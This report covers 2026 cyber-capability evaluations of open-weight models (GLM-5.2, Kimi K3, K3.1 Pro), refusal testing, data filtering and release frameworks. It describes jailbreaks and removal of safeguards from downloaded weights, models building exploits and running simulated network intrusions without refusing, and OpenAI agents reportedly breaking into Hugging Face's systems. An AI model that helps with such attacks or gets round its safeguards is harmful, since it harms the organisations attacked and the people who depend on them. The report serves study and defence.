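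Better safety training would therefore do the most good in the laxest of the capable models. In an open-weight model, the benefit would last only until someone removed the training and shared the altered version, as outsiders had already done with the two altered models in the pilot.

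## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: safeguards on models anyone can download

On June 16, 2026, the Beijing developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.2. A month later Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. Each was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both within weeks, so there is unusually good evidence of what the models could do and how little they refused.

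### What ends when a developer publishes the weights

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that once developers publish a model's weights, they permanently lose the power to monitor users, ban them, fix a faulty filter or withdraw the model. Z.ai can still ban people from its own hosted service, but they can download the same model and keep using it.

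The only safeguards that remain on a downloaded model are its trained refusals and any gaps in its knowledge. Someone with the weights can remove the refusals. The gaps are harder to fill, at least if the developer kept the dangerous material out of the training data from the start.

Publishing a dangerous model is a much worse mistake than publishing a harmless one six months later than necessary, because the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

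These models are too large for most people to run at home. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and CAISI ran it on data-centre chips in the cloud. Many users will therefore use such a model through a hosting company, which could monitor them. But a criminal group with some money and skill can rent the machines and run the model itself.

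### How far GLM-5.2 was behind

The loss of these controls would matter less if the best open-weight models were years behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. To measure the lag, AISI gives an open-weight model a set of hacking tests, finds the closed model that scored about the same, and counts the months between their releases.

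The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in a website. The easiest suit someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, and the hardest usually take an expert with over ten years' experience. With five attempts per task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The same was true at all four difficulty levels, although only eight tasks were at the expert level. Another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched a closed model released five months earlier.

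The upper figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The one AISI describes in detail, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then.

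Irregular also found that GLM-5.2 performed best on short, bounded tasks. A real intrusion takes many steps, and a model that stalls at step 11 still needs a skilled person to take over. AISI can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. If planning is the problem, general improvements to the model could fix it without further training in hacking.

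AISI also compared costs, using the developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though repetition doesn't help much if the model can't do one of the steps.

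The lag figures are approximate. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the results apply only to hacking. The estimates are also coarse, because each lag is measured to the release date of a strong closed model, and these come out every month or two. The gap probably narrowed between 2025 and 2026, but the ranges for the two years overlap, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

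CAISI reached a similar estimate by another route. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

*p* = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of many models on many tests. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving any given task, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better solves it about 91% of the time. By this measure GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in general ability, a lag of six.

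### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI's report is dated July 8, and its parent agency, NIST, released it on July 17 (NIST, 2026). The weights had been public for a month by then, so the findings came too late to affect the release, though defenders could still use them as a warning.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking questions CAISI asked it, each of which stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. Publicly known jailbreaks made little difference and often made the answers less detailed. But the model refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build a working exploit over as many as 300 steps. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.

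GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

The type of request probably explains the difference in the hacking results. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse people who say they intend harm, and technical tasks don't include such statements. If SaferAI's tasks were like CAISI's exploit tasks, the two results are consistent. The biology results are harder to reconcile because GLM-5.2 refused some of CAISI's questions. SaferAI's dual-use tasks may have looked more innocent.

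The exploit tasks are the better measure of how much misuse the refusals prevent, because a competent hacker has no reason to tell the model that the work is criminal. But a model that completes these tasks has not necessarily behaved wrongly, since security teams build exploits too. A model that refused every exploit request would be of little use to them, as SaferAI's own trouble with Opus 4.7 suggests.

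CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without any added filters, as someone who downloads it would run it, but left the hosts' filters on when it tested the refusals of American models. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of safety training. It does reflect the choice a misuser faces, though it may understate how easy GLM-5.2 is to misuse, because CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place and a misuser could remove them.

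Closed models have weaknesses too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. But xAI and Google can fix those for every user of their hosted models.

### What the two governments found in Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27, so a test could in principle still have changed that decision, although the institutes had time for only a few tests. They updated the assessment on August 12.

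On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models did so in six or seven out of ten.

The single success matters more than the average because it shows that K3 can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself, once someone has given it a way in. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and if each attempt had an independent 10% chance, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. But one success in ten is weak evidence of the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Repeated attempts on a real network would also alert its defenders. A company like Anthropic can look for users who keep trying, but no host would notice an attacker who ran K3 privately.

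K3 was much weaker at building exploits. The institutes used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model scores points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. K3 never reached the final stage, which the leading models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

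K3's safeguards did not prevent the exploit work or the simulated attacks. In these tests, K3 was limited only by its ability, and Moonshot's next model could be capable enough to overcome those limits.

### The allegation that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs

The Decoder suggests that distillation from Claude may explain why K3 was so much weaker at exploits than expected from its other abilities. UK AISI and CAISI do not make this claim in their assessment.

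The idea is plausible because a student model learns best what its teacher demonstrates often, and Anthropic's safeguards block much of the work that goes into a finished exploit. A developer that trained on Claude's outputs would therefore collect many examples of ordinary programming and few of advanced hacking. If so, a host's filters would stop individual misusers and also slow the spread of the most dangerous skills to models the host doesn't control.

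But K3's scores are weak evidence that this happened. Building a complete exploit is one of the hardest tasks on the test, so a model that is simply less capable would also fail at that last stage. Better evidence would have to come from records of who sent Claude large numbers of suitable requests, but Anthropic holds those records and competes with Moonshot.

### What later measurements add

Several groups have measured the lag since July, and their figures differ partly because they count from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months at hacking. This gap looks wider than AISI's because it is counted back from October rather than from August, when Z.ai released the model, GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, between a closed model from March with 157 and one from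 April with 162, so it was about four or five months behind at its release.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) distinguishes an open-weight model's lag at release from its lag on a later date. The lag at release is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first had the same score on an index of general ability to when the open-weight model's weights became public. K3 was 95 days behind at its release. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, only because 29 more days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release.

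The lag at release measures how long a capability is available only through a host that can control its use, while the current lag measures how much of an advantage defenders with the best closed models have today. Both can understate the largest companies' lead because, as Raschka notes, these companies may reach a score privately before they release a model.

In December AISI updated its own estimate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed comparably on three new simulated networks with better security than the old ones. Mythos 5 came out in June, so the lag was again about five months, even though K3.1 Pro was only two months behind in general ability. AISI had warned in July that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April, but at least one now has.

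| Source and subject | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | under 7 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 (June) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, hacking | GLM-5.3 (August) | between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 4 to 5 months |
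| AISI, newer simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | Mythos 5 (June) | 5 months |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | Fable 5.1 (September) | 2 months |

How far open models appear to lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or otherwise. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern in CAISI's results. It scored 98.6% to Opus 4.8's 97.1% on a public set of school mathematics problems, but 41.7% to Opus's 60.7% on a private programming test. ExploitBench is public, so its scores may overstate some models' abilities.

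It isn't clear that the gap is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in general ability at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In June 2026 Dborin, in *Prediction*, extended a narrowing trend on one index and projected that the gap would reach zero on December 3. On that day Raschka, using a different index, found a gap of 93 days.

Even if the lag stays constant, the models anyone can download get more dangerous at the same pace as the best closed ones. Lyptus Research estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can handle, measured by how long they take a person, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It also estimated that open-weight models are 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder. If both figures are right, open-weight models can at any given time handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

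### Whether the lag gives defenders enough time

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. The main example is Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview in April. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and judge that GLM-5.3 had made similar abilities available to everyone by September.

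Fasano and colleagues published this analysis with Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if people think open-weight models are dangerous. Epoch AI's index independently supports their claim about timing, since it puts GLM-5.3 only slightly below Mythos Preview. They also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. It would be useful for someone other than a competitor to repeat that comparison.

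Finding a flaw protects nobody until people install the fix. Let *L* be the lag, *a* the time before defenders get access to the better model, *f* the time they need to find and fix a flaw, and *d* the time users take to install the fix. Users are safe from that flaw before the capability spreads only if

*a* + *f* + *d* < *L*

Suppose, for illustration, that the lag is five months. Defenders wait one month for access and take two to fix the flaw, and the slowest users take three more to update. These three delays add up to six months, so the slowest users are exposed for one month. Shortening any of the delays by a month helps as much as lengthening the lag by a month, and companies can often control the delays more easily than governments can control the lag.

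Fixes can also help attackers. When a company publishes a fix before it reaches users, anyone can study the change and find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on Firefox. GLM-5.3 turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. A project like Glasswing, which produces many fixes, could therefore make things worse for a while unless software makers also ship them faster.

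Some organisations can't move that fast. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week but a hospital can't. Early access has also gone mostly to large organisations, so for a small hospital the delay *a* may last until a capable model is on general sale. Five months may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but it's much too short for hospital equipment that someone has to update by hand.

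### What people gain from open weights

Restricting these models would have drawbacks. Users can run them privately, adapt them freely and pay only for the computing. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, also needs access to the weights.

No supplier can change or withdraw a downloaded model. When a US government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, their users had no copy to fall back on. Open weights are more dependable because nobody can recall them, but this also makes them dangerous in the wrong hands.

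Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues for independence with examples that few companies would find profitable. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis, even without a signal. Mozilla advocates open software, but the benefits it describes are hard to dispute.

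But most of them don't depend on the most capable models. The cassava model fits on a phone, and a rule covering only models near the frontier wouldn't apply to it. The harder cases are in security, where defenders may need a strong model that won't refuse. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated and that developers shouldn't publish models with dangerous capabilities at all.

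The Hugging Face case only partly supports Delangue. It shows that a defender needed a permissive model quickly, but trusted access to a closed model could also have met that need if someone had arranged it beforehand. Large companies can usually arrange such access, but a small charity in the middle of an attack probably can't, and an open-weight model may be the only good one it can get.

### What Z.ai and Concordia AI propose instead

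Governments have so far left most of these decisions to developers. The White House's voluntary review of hacking risks reportedly covers only closed models, and China's rules concentrate on political content and social stability, according to The Next Web. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

In November 2026 it published one with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that most safety plans assume a developer can monitor users, check their identity or withdraw the model after release. Its proposals cover only open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in a dangerous area, and they replace the missing controls mainly with stricter decisions before release.

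The first change is that developers should treat open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of capability. A hosted model with a certain level of hacking ability may be acceptable because its host can catch some misuse, but an open-weight model with the same ability lacks that protection. The framework also considers how well society could withstand the harm, so better defences would allow more capable releases.

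The second is worst-case testing. Developers of hosted models can test the product as customers will use it, but Tse and colleagues want open-weight developers to test what a skilled, well-funded group could turn the model into, including versions without safeguards. They think testing what an ordinary user could do isn't enough, because one skilled team can share an altered model with everybody. By this standard, GLM-5.2's refusals on CAISI's 30 hacking questions would be almost no evidence that the model is safe to release.

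The results place a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even if others alter the model | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or hosts the model while it decides about the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a line such as serious help with biological weapons | Suspends or postpones the release |

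The framework favours filtering dangerous material out of the training data and describes this as one of the most durable defences available, though a user can still supply the missing information from elsewhere. After release, it relies on the sites that distribute models and the companies that run them, which can check identities and monitor use. Hidden marks in a model's weights may help trace altered copies, but people can remove them with some effort.

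Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its own servers, and finally published the weights. This gave some defenders a head start, which is the main benefit a staged release can offer. Once the weights are published, a yellow-zone model is as public as a green-zone one. GLM-5.3 still refused nothing in the *CyberDualEval* tests, so the process evidently didn't produce strong refusals.

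The framework is a serious attempt at a hard problem, and it matters that a leading open-weight developer helped write it. But it gives no figure for how much lower the thresholds should be, and it lets the developer decide which zone its own model belongs in, even though the developer gains customers and prestige from releasing it. Its allowance for society's defences is also hard to apply to weights that anyone can download, because a model that is safe enough for a country with well-protected hospitals becomes available on the same day in countries without them.

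Its advice to compare each release with what is already available has a similar weakness. If the comparison includes closed models, an open-weight model that matches one of them seems to add little risk, even though only the closed model has a host who can stop misuse. If it includes only earlier open-weight models, each release may add a small risk that looks acceptable by itself. Tse and colleagues recognise that these small increases can add up to a large risk, and ask developers to review the total periodically. When several developers release models in turn, no single developer is responsible for that total.

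## Kimi K3.1 Pro and Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data because missing knowledge is harder to restore than refusals are to remove. This has worked well in biology experiments but achieved much less in hacking, where Moonshot tried it in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### How a filter works

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn to predict enormous amounts of text. A filter works best if it removes dangerous text before this stage. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most thorough public tests of this idea.

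To avoid handling real weapons instructions, Deep Ignorance tested its filter on a proxy, knowledge of viruses and laboratory techniques that is harmless by itself but related to biological weapons. A program searched every training document for a list of key terms and approved any that contained fewer than two, which was about 92% of them. A classifier could then read the rest and approve the harmless ones. The filtering needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

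O'Brien and colleagues tried a strict and a milder version of the filter. The strict version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about one in twelve. The milder version used the classifier in the final part of training, where it removed about 5% of documents, compared with 9% under the strict version. It replaced them with scientific documents the classifier had approved, so the model still saw a similar amount of science.

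Deep Ignorance then trained several models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GLM-5.2.

Finally, Deep Ignorance tested both the unwanted knowledge and general ability. Its main biology test was easy to game, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the paper dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A harder version required the model to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

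### What the filtered models could do

On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice version, though the best methods that developers apply after training lowered them more. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects outside biology.

Filtering had its biggest advantage when O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the models the missing biology. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles also broke some of those safeguards, but it did not fill the gaps in the filtered models' knowledge. Someone who adapts an open-weight model for an innocent purpose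 could therefore remove a weaker safeguard by accident.

The retraining took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so computing power wouldn't stop a serious attacker from going further. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be a bigger obstacle. The proxy documents and accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The cost and difficulty could stop an amateur, but a government could afford the work.

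Unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge after a model has acquired it, is much easier to reverse than leaving the knowledge out of training, probably because it mostly hides the knowledge. *Tamper-resistant training* simulates attackers retraining a model and adjusts the model until their attempts work less well, but it has so far given limited protection. *DETER* (2026) describes a newer approach that suppresses a subject during pretraining to make it slower to learn later.

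### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the proxy topic, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. This is a serious weakness now that many models can search the web.

How much it matters depends on what the model adds to the information the user supplies, for instance by helping a beginner understand a difficult paper or work out why an experiment failed.

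*Circuit breaking*, a method applied after training, disrupts the internal computations that dangerous topics produce. It made models worse at using the supplied passages. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but no combination resisted every attack the researchers tried.

Filtering is also better at removing knowledge than at preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen, but not to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. If so, filtering works much better against biological weapons than against harassment or fraud.

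### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that deletes whole documents also removes a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens damaged that knowledge less than deleting documents did.

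The effect grew with model size. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

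Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did. This is evidence against the common worry that a model needs to know about a danger to refuse to help with it.

The results are encouraging, but the models were tiny by current standards. The factor of 7,000 also does not measure how hard the knowledge is to restore. The filter was about ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method against attempts to restore it.

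Some developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on some of the excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities.

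### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest example of a developer filtering what a leading open-weight model is trained on and publishing the effect. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

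Moonshot removed the security material from both stages but kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including Linux. The model had three attempts to turn each flaw into a working exploit. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
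| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filter | 90.5% |

The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it, the score would have risen by 57 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, so the filter cancelled only about a sixth of the increase. Percentages near 100 can understate a difference, but odds give a similar result. The odds of success were about 9.5 to 1 without the filter and 4.3 to 1 with it, compared with 0.5 to 1 for K3.

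More attempts could also offset the filter's effect. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would match the unfiltered model's score when given four or five attempts instead of three. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough estimate.

Most of the improvement probably came from skills that Moonshot did not want to remove. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports gains in all of them. To write an exploit, a model must read unfamiliar code, form a theory about what will go wrong, test it and try again. Fixing an ordinary bug takes the same steps, so a model can get better at hacking by practising ordinary programming.

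Moonshot also applied the filter late. It built K3.1 Pro on K3, so the new model started with whatever security knowledge K3 had. According to *DETER*, Rathi and Radford found that a form of token filtering works less well if it starts partway through training. Filtering from the beginning might have worked better, but Moonshot would have had to train a new model from scratch.

Moonshot wanted to avoid advancing AI's hacking abilities beyond what already existed, which is a more modest goal than making the model safe. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. However, on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, K3.1 Pro later did about as well as Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. The filter didn't keep that level of ability from the public.

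Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing both scores. Without the 90.5% figure, outsiders would have seen a large increase in hacking ability but couldn't have told whether the filter had any effect.

### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI used worst-case testing in 2025, well before Z.ai and Concordia AI recommended it, to help decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in several years. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They then made versions of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused requests and were as good at biology or hacking as the researchers could make them, and kept these versions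 private.

They compared the altered versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four tests and did worse on the others. It was generally a little better than existing open-weight models, but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Training for hacking made little difference. Neither the altered model nor o3 solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The altered model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

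The comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to existing risks, because Wallace and colleagues didn't improve the rival open-weight models in the same way. But they also didn't try to restore the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker might have got further than they did.

OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training. This seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites this as a case where filtering was ineffective. But halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, because a model trained on 50 descriptions of a technique instead of 100 may learn it just as well.

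Worst-case testing measures only what people can do with a model at the time of the test. Someone with better methods or tools may be able to do more with the same model two years later. A developer therefore needs to leave a margin between the test result and the level it considers dangerous.

### One unfiltered model

Every copy of a model trained on filtered data has the same gaps in dangerous knowledge, and so do altered versions unless someone fills them. Outsiders can also test a downloaded model for these gaps, so they don't have to rely on the developer's word.

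But each developer has to choose to filter, and attackers can use models from developers who don't go as far. By Moonshot's figures, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which is also an open model, solved 85.7% of the tasks. Moonshot's own model would have solved 90.5% without filtering. The filter lowered that score by 9.5 points, but it lowered the best score available to an attacker choosing between the two models by only 4.8 points. That benefit will disappear if another developer publishes a model that scores 90.5%.

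Filtering can therefore achieve most when the filtered model would otherwise be clearly the best one available, and only until a rival catches up.

The compute needed for filtering is unlikely to be the main obstacle to wider adoption. O'Brien and colleagues' filter took little compute to run, and they published the code. Most leading developers already do some basic filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what their filters removed or how well they worked. Competition is probably a bigger obstacle, at least to filtering out hacking knowledge, because a developer that removes too much may have a worse programming assistant than its rivals.

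Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training is more promising for biology than for hacking. Few customers choose a chatbot for its knowledge of dangerous viruses, so the developer of a general-purpose model loses little by removing it. That knowledge also comes from a fairly small part of the training data, whereas nearly any programming exercise may improve a model's hacking.

### What biologists and defenders lose

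A company can relax a refusal for a user it trusts, but knowledge it left out of a model is unavailable to every user, vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. Rathi and Radford's experiment suggests how large the loss could be if a filter covered a whole field. They tried to filter out all of medicine, and their models answered ordinary health questions correctly about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model did. A real filter would be much narrower, but doctors also need to understand the viruses that could be used as weapons.

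A biologist could retrain an open-weight model on the subject that was left out. But if a university laboratory can do that easily, a well-funded group with worse intentions probably can too.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that filtering is a mistake in cybersecurity even if it works. Defenders have long attacked their own systems to find weaknesses. Skilled hackers used to be scarce, so criminals saved tailored attacks for valuable targets. AI makes it affordable to attack thousands of small organisations, even if most attempts fail. Defenders can't match that by hand, so they need AI that can find weaknesses before criminals do.

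Zhuo and colleagues also doubt that filtering can work. They think hacking ability comes mostly from general reasoning and programming, which a model keeps when examples of exploits are removed from its training data. Moonshot's result fits this view well. The remaining 81% is too high to protect anyone, and the lost 9.5 points might have helped a company test its own software.

Security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that wide access would help defenders more than attackers, because defenders are more numerous, have more computing power and can check software before they release it. Serious attackers are likely to choose open-weight models over closed ones, where a company may notice them. Saxe would therefore make strong hacking ability widely available in closed models, with monitoring to catch abuse, and have American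 companies publish more open weights.

Defenders have these advantages, but unevenly. Wide access helps a small hospital only if someone else finds the flaw in its software, fixes it and gets the fix installed.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) offers some evidence on how attackers and defenders fare when such a model becomes public. He considers GLM-5.3 as capable as Claude Mythos and notes that the disaster some people had predicted didn't follow the release of its weights. But he was writing in late October, after a wave of critical software flaws and reports that emergency response teams were under strain, and he admitted to being nervous about his view. A few weeks is too short to settle the question.

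The main reply to the defenders' objection is that a developer can publish a filtered model and give vetted defenders a stronger one through trusted access. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. Zhuo and colleagues want to confine the most capable hacking systems to closely audited test networks and authorised users. Defenders elsewhere would get the results, such as fixes and separate AI systems trained only for defence. This proposal is compatible with filtering public models, though Zhuo and colleagues expect little from the filter.

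An open-weight developer could do the same. Moonshot has already trained a version of K3.1 Pro without the filter and could offer it to vetted security teams from its own servers. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues suggest taking advantage of filtering's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use information supplied to it. A host could connect the model to a restricted library for trusted scientists and disconnect the library for everyone else.

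As with Anthropic's programmes, people without institutional backing would probably find it harder to get the stronger model. Moonshot defends open access partly because it helps people check old code that rarely gets a security review. Volunteers maintain much of that code, and they lose out whenever filtering lowers a public model's score.

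## The June 2026 US order that took two models offline

Developers filter training data and train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. A government may want to act after release, if a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The United States did so in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide.

### From the executive order to the withdrawal

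On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were capable enough. The order states that nothing in that part authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

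Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9, and Amazon researchers soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even one who was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

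Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models within hours. Its older models stayed available.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. This let a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use the model again. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

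### Whether using a hosted model is an export

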